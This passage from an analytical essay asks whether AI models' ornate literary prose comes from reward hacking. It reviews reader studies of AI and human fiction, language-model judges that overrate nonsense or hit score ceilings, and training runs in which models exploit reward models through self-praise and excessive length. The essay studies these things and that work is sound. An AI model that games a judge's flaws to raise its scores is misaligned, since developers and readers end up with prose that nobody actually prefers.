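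To isolate the effect of an AI label, Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write one story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people. They told half that AI had written it and let the other half believe it was Brown's. In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the co-author Justin Berg says that readers who believe AI is involved enjoy the work less "even when the content is identical". The Michigan researchers, who used ChatGPT's writing, tried to shrink this penalty with changes such as altering the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, or describing the work as a collaboration, but Berg says none of these reliably worked. Chu's experiments also found the penalty, and the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) notes that it applied to human stories whenever readers thought AI had written them.

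The evidence that authorship labels affect readers' judgments is more consistent than the evidence that readers prefer AI text. Chu's readers, for example, did not prefer it. Every reader in Sears and Weisberg's main experiment saw a label, so a penalty for the AI label would produce the same results as a bonus for the human label.

Only the effect of the text itself matters for reward hacking. When a reward model learns from people choosing between two outputs of a model, both outputs have the same kind of author, so the author label can't favor either and the reward model can learn only which text people like.

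### Easy prose and ornate prose

Why did readers like the AI's texts? Both research teams give much the same answer, and it isn't ornament.

When participants in the poetry experiment explained their guesses, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery think the imitations in the rating experiment scored well in large part because readers could tell what they were about and what mood they were meant to convey. The Plath imitation was about sadness, the Whitman imitation was about the beauty of nature, and the imitations rarely used complex metaphors. In contrast, one of the real poems was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire of a defunct newspaper that mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist.

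Weisberg similarly says that the AI stories are clearer, more direct and easier to process, and that they usually state their themes outright instead of leaving readers to work them out from what the characters say and do. She and Sears also suggest that AI fiction tends to be more upbeat, and that a model trained on a great deal of text smooths away individual quirks. All of these explanations were offered after the fact. Neither team varied how easy the texts were to read, so ease of reading is still only a good hypothesis.

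ChatGPT's poems had few complex metaphors and an easier vocabulary than the human ones, so they were plainer by two of the three marks of ornate writing. The exception was the third mark, rhythm, where the imitations had their largest lead. Of all the imitations, 89% rhymed throughout, against 40% of the human poems. Lay readers may well enjoy a strong, regular beat, but it also makes verse easier to follow, so this result doesn't clearly show that they prefer ornament to ease.

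Ornateness and difficulty often go together, since a rare word or a strange image takes time to work out, but they can come apart. Go back to the cold kitchen. The plain version was easy, and the version with the lodger and the mouth was ornate and fairly hard. Here is one that is ornate and easy:

*The kitchen was as cold as ice when she came down, and the back door creaked like an old man's knees.*

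And one that is plain but hard:

*She came down. The door, again. She put on his coat.*

The last version has no figures of speech and no word a child wouldn't know, but a reader still has to work out who left the door open, whose coat it is and why she puts it on. Much published short fiction requires that kind of work. A lay reader who prefers an AI story to a published one may be avoiding it, in which case her preference doesn't show how she would choose between the plain kitchen and the one with the lodger.

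The experiments therefore do little to confirm or refute the second premise of the defense, that lay readers prefer ornate prose. Readers who mainly want ease might tolerate ornament in a story that is otherwise easy to follow, enjoy it only when the images are familiar, or dislike it. If they dislike it, a judge that rewards ornament would be pushing the model away from what lay readers want, and the 2024 finding that readers preferred AI poems would count slightly against the defense.

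### Varying ornament alone

A University of Florida experiment came close to testing this directly. According to the university's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*, ChatGPT wrote a short story, and the researchers then wrote a version with the same storyline, embellished with metaphor, simile and vivid imagery. They also varied whether readers thought a human or a bot had written what they read. The university's headline was that whether a script is AI- or human-written "may not make a difference to viewers".

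That is weak evidence against a strong taste for ornament. There was only one storyline, and ChatGPT wrote the plainer version while people wrote the embellished one, so the author changed along with the style. The embellishment was also meant to warm the tone, so readers may have responded to the warmth rather than the similes.

A better experiment would use many short passages, say sixty, on different subjects and in different genres. People would write half of the passages and a model the other half, with one writer producing every version of a given passage. Each passage would have a plain and an ornate version that describe the same events, end the same way and make their point equally openly. The two versions should also be similar in length, which is difficult because ornament adds words. The kitchen with the lodger has 29 words and the plain kitchen 14. Cutting the ornate version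 would remove the ornament being tested, so the writer would have to lengthen the plain one with literal detail, such as what was on the table.

Readers would compare the two versions blind and choose the one they'd rather keep reading. The experimenters would also time the reading and ask a question or two about what happened in the passage, because nobody can reliably judge whether the ornate version is harder just by looking at it. To fully separate ornateness from difficulty, each passage could have four versions: plain and easy, plain and hard, ornate and easy, and ornate and hard.

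The number of passages matters as much here as it did for the stories. Suppose the true win rate for ornate versions varies by about 10 percentage points from one passage to another. With 3,000 choices spread over sixty passages, the average win rate would have an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, small enough to distinguish a real preference of 55% from an even split. With the same 3,000 choices spread over three passages, the uncertainty would be nearly 6 points, which is too large to detect that preference.

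If lay readers prefer the ornate version at both levels of difficulty, they like ornament and the premise is sound. If they prefer the easy versions but choose ornate and plain ones equally often, they were choosing ease. If they prefer ornament only in the easy versions, they enjoy it when it takes no effort to read, which would justify ornament in easy prose but not in difficult prose.

Two additions would connect the experiment to training. The first is to test versions of each passage with one, three and six figures of speech. If training on a judge can push ornament too far, readers' approval should rise and then fall as the number increases. The second is to ask the same readers to reread the passages and choose again a week later, which would separate their first preference from a more considered one. None of the experiments with poems or stories tried this.

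## Where trained readers disagree with lay readers

Most of those experiments recruited only lay readers, so they can't separate the effect of the texts from the effect of who read them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon gave the same pairs of texts to trained and lay readers. When the AI text came from a model given only a prompt, the two groups reached opposite verdicts.

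### The same pairs for both groups

The researchers chose 50 established authors, among them Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Sally Rooney, and recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs. For each author, three of these writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in that author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same prompt. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt covering the same events.

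The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through a paid research platform. Three trained readers and 19 lay readers compared each pair blind and in random order. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In another, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. Readers made 10,920 judgments in total, including those on a later set of pairs from specially trained models.

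All three models date from 2024, so the results describe the writing of that generation of models. Trained readers who study in the same programs as the human writers may also share their idea of good prose, so some of their preference for the human excerpts could come from familiarity with that style of writing.

### From odds ratios to win rates

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Their statistical model has two rows for every judgment, one for each excerpt, and each row records whether the reader chose that excerpt. The odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If the AI's win rate is p, the AI excerpt's odds are p ÷ (1 − p) and the human excerpt's are (1 − p) ÷ p, so

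odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

and, solving for p,

win rate = √(odds ratio) ÷ (1 + √(odds ratio))

For trained readers judging the prompted models, the odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13. The formula converts this to an AI win rate of about 27%, not the 12% that would follow from reading the ratio as 13 AI wins for every 100 human wins. The 27% is approximate because the published ratio averages over three prompted models. For the specially trained models, the formula reproduces the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 58% and 70%.

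| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Lay | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained on one author's works | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Trained on one author's works | Lay | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When judging closeness to the original author's style, trained readers chose the prompted models about 29% of the time and lay readers about half the time. So lay readers didn't think the models imitated Woolf any better than the human writers did, though they found the models' prose slightly better written.

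### A majority without agreement

Lay readers chose the prompted AI's excerpt 57% of the time, but they hardly agreed about which AI excerpts were good (kappa = 0.08). Kappa would be 1 if every reader preferred the AI in the same 57 of every 100 pairs and the human in the other 43, and 0 if readers split 57 to 43 on every pair.

A kappa of 0.08 means that two lay readers given the same pair of excerpts, one by AI and one by a human, chose the same one about 55% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two trained readers chose the same one about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance.

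Low agreement on each pair is equally consistent with every lay reader leaning slightly toward AI prose and with 57% of them always choosing it while the rest never do. Kappa can't distinguish these cases because both split every pair the same way, so low agreement doesn't show that most lay readers consistently prefer AI prose. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at each reader's choices across many pairs.

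Carelessness could also lower kappa. Chakrabarty and colleagues required a written reason for each choice and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two excerpts can total 900 words, which take much longer than that to read. Still, careless answers would pull the win rate toward 50%, so they can't have produced the preference for the AI's prose and may have made it look smaller.

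Differences in time and pay may account for some of the disagreement between trained and lay readers. Trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour. Someone paid $7.50 per comparison has more reason to read closely, so the trained readers' choices probably reflect more considered preferences than the lay readers' choices do. The experiment can't separate the effect of training in writing from the effects of time and pay.

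Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 57% win rate means that a reward model fitted to these lay readers' choices would score the average prompted AI excerpt about 0.3 points above the human one. A reward model fitted to the trained readers' choices would score it about a point below. Over thousands of training steps, even a slight preference that readers barely share could become a strong habit in the prose of the model being trained.

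### What the trained readers disliked

Both groups explained their choices in two or three sentences, and the trained readers' explanations are fairly specific. One pair of passages imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, in a scene where a man comes out to everyone he knows by email and feels let down when nobody minds. GPT-4o's version compares his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that follow to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two of them picked out the spaghetti, and two picked out the tarot cards. One questioned why reactions would "unspool" in technicolor. Two complained that the closing lines repeated what was already plain, and one praised the human excerpt for giving a clearer picture of the man in sentences without imagery.

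These complaints concern two habits, using ornament that doesn't fit and spelling things out. Weisberg thinks spelling things out helped the AI stories with her lay readers. If she is right, the same habit can appeal to lay readers and put off trained ones.

Clichés are a further complaint, and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured them. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, list the stock phrases in each excerpt, and two of the researchers separately struck out any that weren't really clichés. They kept only the phrases that both had accepted, and calculated

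cliché density = (words in clichés ÷ all words in the excerpt) × 100

The sentence about the kitchen as cold as ice, where the back door creaked like an old man's knees, has 21 words. If the researchers marked only "as cold as ice", 4 of them would count, for a cliché density of 19. The sentence with the pewter-coloured lodger is far more ornate but would probably score zero. Cliché density therefore measures only one of the faults ornate prose can have.

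Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a commercial program that scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones. Among trained readers, the odds of choosing an excerpt as better written were about 7.5 times lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0. High scores did not have this effect among lay readers.

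This adds little to the win rates, though it looks like evidence that trained readers penalize whatever the detector picks up. Nearly all the human excerpts scored close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts close to 1, so the score is almost a label for who wrote the text. The factor of 7.5 is close to 1 ÷ 0.13, the inverse of the odds ratio.

In a further analysis, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and trained readers' choices, and three such measurable features of style together accounted for 25.4%. About three quarters of the link remains unexplained. Misplaced images and redundant endings, which these readers complained about in their own words, may explain some of the rest.

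### Prose that both groups preferred

The disagreement shrank when the researchers trained the model on the books of the writers it was imitating. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors from their list, cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it further to turn each description back into the original passage. They left the passages on which the test excerpts were based out of the training. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with the three human imitations of the same author.

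Trained readers now chose the AI's excerpt as better written 58% of the time, and lay readers 70% of the time. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new excerpts, and cliché density no longer explained a measurable part of trained readers' choices. On the scene with the coming-out email, all three trained readers switched to the AI's excerpt, and two praised its narrative voice. One of these readers called the excerpt heavily stylized, and it likens the friends' replies to a "turbocharged Like button". So the trained readers objected to the figures of speech the prompted model chose, not to figures of speech in general.

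The 58% among trained readers is nearly the same as the 57% that lay readers gave the prompted models, but trained readers mostly agreed on which AI excerpts succeeded. Their kappa on these pairs was 0.67, so any two of them agreed about 84% of the time. Lay readers agreed with each other little more than before, although the AI's average win rate had risen by 13 points.

This matters for the charge of reward hacking because a model can learn to exploit one group's approval as a proxy for the other's. Here a single change in training raised the win rate in both groups, from about 27% to 58% in one and from about 57% to 70% in the other, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between them. At least some of the dispute over AI prose is therefore about a style that neither group likes best.

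The result also weakens the claim that the default style gives ordinary readers what they want. Lay readers slightly preferred the prompted models' prose to the human imitations, which fits that claim. But they preferred the fine-tuned models' prose, which lacks the default style's usual features, by a wider margin. A judge that rewarded the default style over the fine-tuned one would go against the preferences of lay readers as well as trained ones.

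That conclusion is limited because no reader compared a prompted excerpt with a fine-tuned one directly. The first set of pairs covered 50 authors and three models, while the second covered 30 authors and one model. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts. The researchers regenerated those that left out required content, then had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward sentences. The median author's model beat the human imitators 67% of the time, but 21 lay readers and 3 trained readers judged each pair, so figures for individual authors mostly reflect lay readers' preferences.

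During fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce an author's sentences, and no judge scored their output. The experiment therefore shows that a 2024 model can write in a style that pleases both trained and lay readers, but not that training on a judge's scores would produce such a style.

### Readers one at a time

If lay readers hardly agree with one another, averaging their choices may hide real differences in what they value. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modeled each reader separately. They pooled five public datasets containing 1,471 stories and synopses, some written by humans and some by AI, with ratings from 101 readers. The readers were 68 business students, 10 paid online workers, 10 literature students, and 13 critics, writers or other literary professionals.

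The study measured 17 features of each text. Some describe the surface, such as average sentence length, a readability index based on syllables, and vocabulary variety. Others describe coherence, such as whether the same characters and objects recur from one sentence to the next and how many themes the text covers. Another set tracks emotion, including how much the mood changes over the story. One feature measures how predictable the text is to a small language model, on the assumption that original text is harder to predict.

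Marco and colleagues picture a reader's judgment as a weighted sum:

appeal to the reader = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₁₇ × feature₁₇

Each reader applies their own weights w to a text's feature values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic development, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. A reader who weights readability at 0.7 and thematic development at 0.3 gives the first story 0.72 and the second 0.55. A reader with the weights reversed gives them 0.48 and 0.75, so the two readers rank the stories in opposite order.

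A simple sum of features predicted readers' choices less well than a method that allows features to interact. Marco and colleagues took every pair of texts that a reader had scored differently and computed the difference in each feature. For each reader, they then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict which text the reader had preferred. They measured how much each feature contributed to each forest's predictions and grouped readers with similar results.

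The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, relied on readability and on richness of language, such as sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, relied more on how themes develop, on rhetorical variety and on how feeling changes through the story. Marco and colleagues argue that this division explains why earlier comparisons of AI and human writing contradict one another. AI texts do well with readers who prioritize the features these texts have.

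The first group's priorities seem to reflect a taste for prose that is both rich and easy, which would favor a sentence like the one about the kitchen as cold as ice. This inference is uncertain because the importance measure shows that a feature helped to predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader liked or disliked it. A forest that relies on sentence length could belong to a reader who likes long sentences or one who dislikes them.

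The two groups also read different texts, which may partly explain why their ratings differed. All 68 business students rated the same 122 film synopses, half of them written by a small language model. The 13 professionals rated other texts, in which the human writing was of prize-worthy quality and included stories from The New Yorker and synopses by the Spanish novelist Patricio Pron.

The earlier studies that Marco and colleagues set out to reconcile share this difficulty. Across most of them, the human writers were stronger when the readers were more expert, so either change could explain the results. Lay readers preferred a small model's synopses to those of average writers. Writing students rated models and other students roughly equal. In two separate studies, literary experts preferred professional writers to large models. Porter and Machery's poetry experiment is the exception, because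 lay readers preferred the AI's poems even to those of famous poets. The 150 shared pairs of Chakrabarty and colleagues are better evidence that the reader matters, because only the reader changed. Marco and colleagues' profiles suggest how readers might differ.

They also cite research that may help explain the prompted models' stock phrases. In 2024, Lu and colleagues computed a "creativity index" based on how much of a text could be rebuilt from snippets found on the web. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and training a model on human preferences lowered its score by about 30%. This suggests that preference training is one source of secondhand phrasing. That is hard to reconcile with Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that most of the rise in predictability came earlier, when models imitated example answers. However, the two measures differ, and neither counts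 ornament.

### A disputed prize

So far, trained readers have been the ones who object to ornate AI prose, but a literary dispute in 2026 began with trained readers who admired such prose.

According to The Free Press (2026), the Commonwealth Short Story Prize's readers and a panel of five, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut 7,806 unpublished stories to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The literary magazine Granta published the five in May. Within days, some readers claimed that an AI had written one of them.

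The lines that readers cited are ornate. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* quotes one they found incomprehensible: "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". The prize panelist for the story's region had called its language "sublime" and praised its precision and economy. Another reader said it resembled a parody of fiction from creative writing programs.

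The claim about AI remains unproven. The strongest evidence for it came from Pangram, the company whose detector Chakrabarty and colleagues used. In a post about the prize, Pangram reported strong signs of AI use in three of the five 2026 winners and one of the five 2025 winners. Pangram sells the detector, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

In the experiment with trained and lay readers, the detector raised no false alarms on 150 human excerpts. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, and the writers of those excerpts all lived in the United States and came from a few programs there. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, which would matter a good deal for this prize. However, Pangram checked winners back to 2012, and the stories it reported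 were all recent. If the detector were mistaking Commonwealth English for AI, it would probably have flagged older winners too.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to its director-general in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026). It didn't use detection tools because it had concerns about ownership and consent and considers the tools inconclusive on their own. It concluded that the writers hadn't used AI to write the winning stories. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the author of the disputed story denied using AI. The story went on to win the overall prize. Granta has stopped publishing the winners, and The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports that the Foundation postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January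 while it reviews the rules.

If the author wrote the story unaided, a panel of readers with literary expertise picked a very ornate story out of thousands, while other people took its ornament as a sign of AI. Complaints that prose "sounds like AI" would then also apply to a human style that some professionals admire, and a high score from an AI judge would match the panel's choice.

If an AI did write the winning story, the panel's choice would conflict less than it might seem with the trained readers who chose prompted AI excerpts only 27% of the time. That rate describes typical excerpts against typical human rivals, while a prize goes to an exceptional story. Even if most AI stories lost in the early rounds, an unusually good one could get through, especially if somebody had edited it or chosen it from many attempts.

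Either way, people with literary expertise don't always dislike ornate prose. Farook says that at least seven people read each winning story over several rounds, so the panel's preference was more considered than one formed in a few minutes on a paid research platform. The panel also had reason to think it was reading human writing, because entrants had to confirm that their stories were their own work, whereas many of the objectors came to the story after the accusation had spread. People like a text less when they believe an AI wrote it, so that belief may explain part of the disagreement.

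## Where language-model judges depart from human readers

The disputed prize story had admirers as well as critics. Ornate prose would be harder to defend if a model judge rated it highly and no reader admired it. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, set out to produce such prose.

### High marks for nonsense

Heilig began with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words related to the body, film noir, technical jargon and so on, and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he repeated the tests many times and found that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher. One of the most extreme versions, which begins "Goetterdaemmerung's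 corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", also scored well. The effect persisted when he turned on the models' "reasoning" features, which make them work through a question before answering.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. By March 2026 he had extended his tests to GPT-5.4, then the newest model in the series. The research had not yet been peer-reviewed.

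Here is the cold kitchen in the same manner:

*Marrow of the kitchen, encrypted frost. The door, a liturgy of hinges, haemorrhaged north.*

The sentence with the lodger was ornate, but a reader could still tell that a room was cold and a door was open, which nobody could tell from this one. A judge that responds to the density of images and rare words, and not to whether they make sense together, might rate the two about equally. A lay reader who enjoys the lodger sentence could well give up on this one.

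The judge's high ratings of Heilig's extreme sentences look like errors, since it is hard to think of readers who would agree with them, except perhaps lovers of experimental poetry. But The Star reports no human ratings of the sentences. This matters a good deal for the versions in the middle of his series, because adding one film-noir image to the man in the rain may improve the passage for most readers. One could locate the error by having lay and trained readers rate the whole series and finding the point where their ratings fall while the judge's keep rising.

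A judge that overrates nonsense could also distort training, even though a competent model seldom writes pure nonsense. If scores rise with each small step away from plain prose, the slightly stranger version in each group gets the highest score, and after enough steps the model could be writing prose that no reader would have chosen.

Heilig believes, based on the models' behavior, that OpenAI optimized GPT-5 to write what other models rate highly. That would explain why GPT-5 writes strange literary prose and why GPT models rate such prose highly, but a simpler explanation is that the models learned the same preferences from much the same text. OpenAI's training records could settle the matter, as could ratings of GPT-5's prose at several stages of its training. After publishing his first experiment, Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment".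 He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them, but a later version may simply have learned from web pages discussing his work.

Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, accepts that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgment, but he told the news agency AFP that it isn't clear "that it's so very different for human beings". He has a point. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) took its wording from an earlier experiment in which people rated the profoundness of statements, and used a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). One version of the prompt warned the models about sentences such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity", whose words make no sense together. The models of the time still rated statements too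 generously, but psychologists had originally devised the test for humans.

Heilig's experiment can't show whether people share GPT's weakness. If hurried readers rate the passage about the man in the rain lower as the nonsense increases, while GPT rates it higher, the judge is wrong about what those readers like. If they are as impressed as GPT, the judge has predicted their first preference correctly, but the nonsense has fooled them, and they might change their minds on rereading. A developer would need to respond differently to each case.

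### A hundred human stories and a hundred AI stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and an AI judge, a single large open model, rate the same stories on creativity and ten related qualities. They drew 100 stories at random from a collection of posts to a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to one another's prompts. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 more stories, using 100 other prompts from the collection. Neither the people nor the judge was told who wrote each story.

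People saw little difference between the human and AI stories. On average, they rated the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27. Of the eleven qualities rated, only authenticity and elaboration (how detailed a story is) showed a gap larger than chance would easily produce. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them. The table shows how far the AI stories led on each quality and the largest possible lead, which is 5 minus the judge's average mark for the human stories.

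| Quality | AI lead, people | AI lead, judge | Largest lead possible with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.47 |
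| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's marks as a systematic self-preference, meaning that a model favors text like its own. The table also supports a milder description, that on most qualities the judge seems to exaggerate a slight preference people share. People and the judge lean the same way on ten of the eleven qualities, all except surprise. The judge's lead for the AI stories is larger on nine, and averages 0.40 points against 0.14 for people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who rated a story highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on others, and most of the leads in their ratings could be due to chance.

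"Self-preference" is also a loose name for this result. The judge gave perfect marks to stories by models from five different companies, so it wasn't picking out its own work. It may have been responding to features that AI stories share, or just to polish. The human stories were forum posts, presumably written quickly and without an editor, and a judge that rewards smooth sentences would mark them down even without favoring AI writing. Using better human writing would help separate these explanations. The 150 pairs that Chakrabarty and colleagues used would suit this test because lay and trained readers reached opposite verdicts on them, so the judge's results could be compared with both.

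### When nearly every story gets full marks

The judge's creativity scores have a ceiling effect, meaning that too many are at the top of the scale for differences to be visible. The human stories averaged 4.90 out of 5. If the judge gave whole marks, at least 90 of the 100 human stories must have received a 5, along with all 100 AI stories. The judge favored the AI stories on creativity by only a tiny margin because there was almost no room for a larger one. The same is true of elaboration, the other quality on which the judge favored AI by less than people did.

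The ceiling may also make the judge look worse than it is. Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's rankings of the human stories with people's rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration, while creativity had 0.23 and surprise 0.01. They concluded that judges of this kind are fundamentally unreliable for assessing creativity without human help.

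But a judge that gives 90 stories the same mark can't score anywhere near 1. There are 4,950 ways to pair 100 stories. If the judge gave 90 of them a 5 and the other ten a 4, it put only 90 × 10 = 900 of those pairs in any order. Even if people ranked exactly those ten stories last, and had no ties among their own ratings, tau would be

√(900 ÷ 4,950) ≈ 0.43

A tau of 0.23 is about half of that. It would mean that people agreed with the judge on roughly three quarters of the pairs it put in order, which is decent for creativity and close to how often two trained readers agreed about the prompted AI excerpts. The estimate depends on the number of ties on each side, and it shows only that the judge could spot a few weak stories. The judge still did poorly on surprise, because its marks there varied more and a good judge could have done much better than 0.01.

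Even a strong preference for AI prose may not affect training, because every version in a training group is AI text. If the judge adds half a point to all of them, the update stays the same. The update depends on how the judge ranks AI stories against one another, and on six qualities this judge didn't rank them at all. If every version in a group scores 5, the model can't learn anything from the scores.

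The judge's marks for AI stories varied a lot only on usefulness. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for usefulness and half a point or less for each of the other qualities. If a developer trained on the total of all eleven marks, usefulness would decide most of the rankings, even though it is an odd criterion for a short story. It is also one of four qualities on which the judge's marks for human stories had no statistically reliable link with people's. A developer could avoid the ceiling by asking the judge to compare pairs, as Motwani and colleagues did, or by using a reward model, whose scores have no maximum.

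A preference for AI text could still do damage at other stages, because developers also use models to choose the examples that later models learn from. A judge like this one would discard human stories in favor of AI ones. Tutone and colleagues warn of a loop in which models trained on such selections and judged by other models grow steadily more alike.

### Predictability, structure and vocabulary

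Tutone and colleagues also found that people's creativity ratings were most closely associated with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's ratings were most closely associated with elaboration and had no link with surprise.

They then calculated how predictable each story was to the judge, using the probabilities it assigned to the story's words. Less predictable stories tended to get lower marks from the judge on every quality. The correlation was weak for creativity and surprise but moderate for novelty and originality, so the stories the judge rated most original were often ones it found easy to predict. People also slightly favored predictable stories, but none of the correlations for their ratings was stronger than −0.23. If later training makes a model's stories more predictable, as Nik Khah and Bahreini found, a judge like this would reward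 the change more than readers would.

In the same study, people's ratings of creativity had a correlation of 0.07 with Lu and colleagues' "creativity index", the measure based on snippets from the web. So preference training may well lower the index without readers noticing any loss.

None of this isolates style. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, came closer by damaging five famous literary passages in controlled ways. One version simplified the vocabulary, another simplified the structure, and a third replaced the author's distinctive voice with a generic one. He then had a model, DeepSeek R1, score each version out of 10, and repeated the whole exercise five times. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by 0.41 points on average, with an uncertainty of 0.46, so the effect was hardly different from zero. Damaging the structure lowered it by 2.8 points and damaging the voice by 2.3.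 A second model, Qwen's QwQ, showed the same broad pattern.

On this evidence, a judge doesn't simply reward rare words. Earlier in the study, the model scored 30 real texts, from novels to anonymous forum posts, and difficulty mattered little there too. News reports were the hardest to read by the usual formulas, at about a twelfth-grade level, and scored 6 out of 10. The literary passages were at about a seventh-grade level and scored around 9.

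Fame may account for part of the result, however. In its written reasoning, the model named the author or the work for six of the 30 texts. Four of those six were literary, and they averaged 9.5, while the one literary passage it didn't name, by James Baldwin, got an 8. A passage by Virginia Woolf may still be recognizable with simpler words, but probably not without her voice, and removing her voice lowered its score by 5.7 points. Removing George Orwell's voice lowered his score by 0.4, perhaps because his plain style left less to remove. Moëll tried to measure the effect of fame by writing imitations of five authors on new subjects. The imitations averaged 7.8 against 9.3 for the originals, but as he says, they were also worse.

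One detail of that test points the other way. The imitation of Toni Morrison, in which a barn remembers and holds the weight of screams, averaged 9.0 over repeated runs. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, whose own prose is quiet and plain, averaged 5.8. With one passage for each author, the gap may show only that Moëll imitated Morrison better than Ishiguro. But a judge that favors figurative prose would also be expected to produce such a gap.

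Heilig's result and Moëll's don't necessarily conflict. Heilig added strange words to bare sentences and tested GPT models, while Moëll removed unusual words from celebrated passages and tested DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. Adding rare words to a dull text could easily raise a judge's rating even if removing them from a brilliant one barely changes it. The models may also apply different criteria. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared 14 models' evaluations of literary style and found that Command R's cited voice and naturalness about three times as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Averaged over all 14, cues of vocabulary and sound came up only 3 to 4% of the time.

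Those citations may be a poor guide to what raises a score. Moëll's model praised vocabulary in its reasoning but hardly reacted when he simplified the vocabulary. Judges also disagree with one another. Those that Li and colleagues tested matched the screenwriters' choices at quite different rates, so they must have chosen differently on many pairs. One judge may therefore lack another's flaw, and a fault that a model learns from one may lower its score with the other.

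### What models learn from a judge's scores

Training a model on a judge and reading what it writes can show which flaws matter. Jia and colleagues reported two habits found this way, excessive length and self-praise, neither of which has much to do with ornate prose. At the rate they measured with a score-only reward model, about 220 words of a 1,000-word response would be self-praise.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports a longer decline. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between stories. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps and about 100,000 stories. The researchers also tested saved versions of the writer on a separate benchmark, in which another model, GLM 5.2, scored 96 stories on 22 criteria. On that benchmark, the writer's score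 peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had dropped to 54.8 by the last step.

The scores for the stories rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues found with their gold reward model. But GLM 5.2 is itself a judge, and no people rated the stories. In a parallel experiment on counseling, the researchers checked GLM 5.2 against two other models, whose scores also rose and then fell, but they had only GLM 5.2 for the stories. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also requires a fall below the starting point, not just from the peak.

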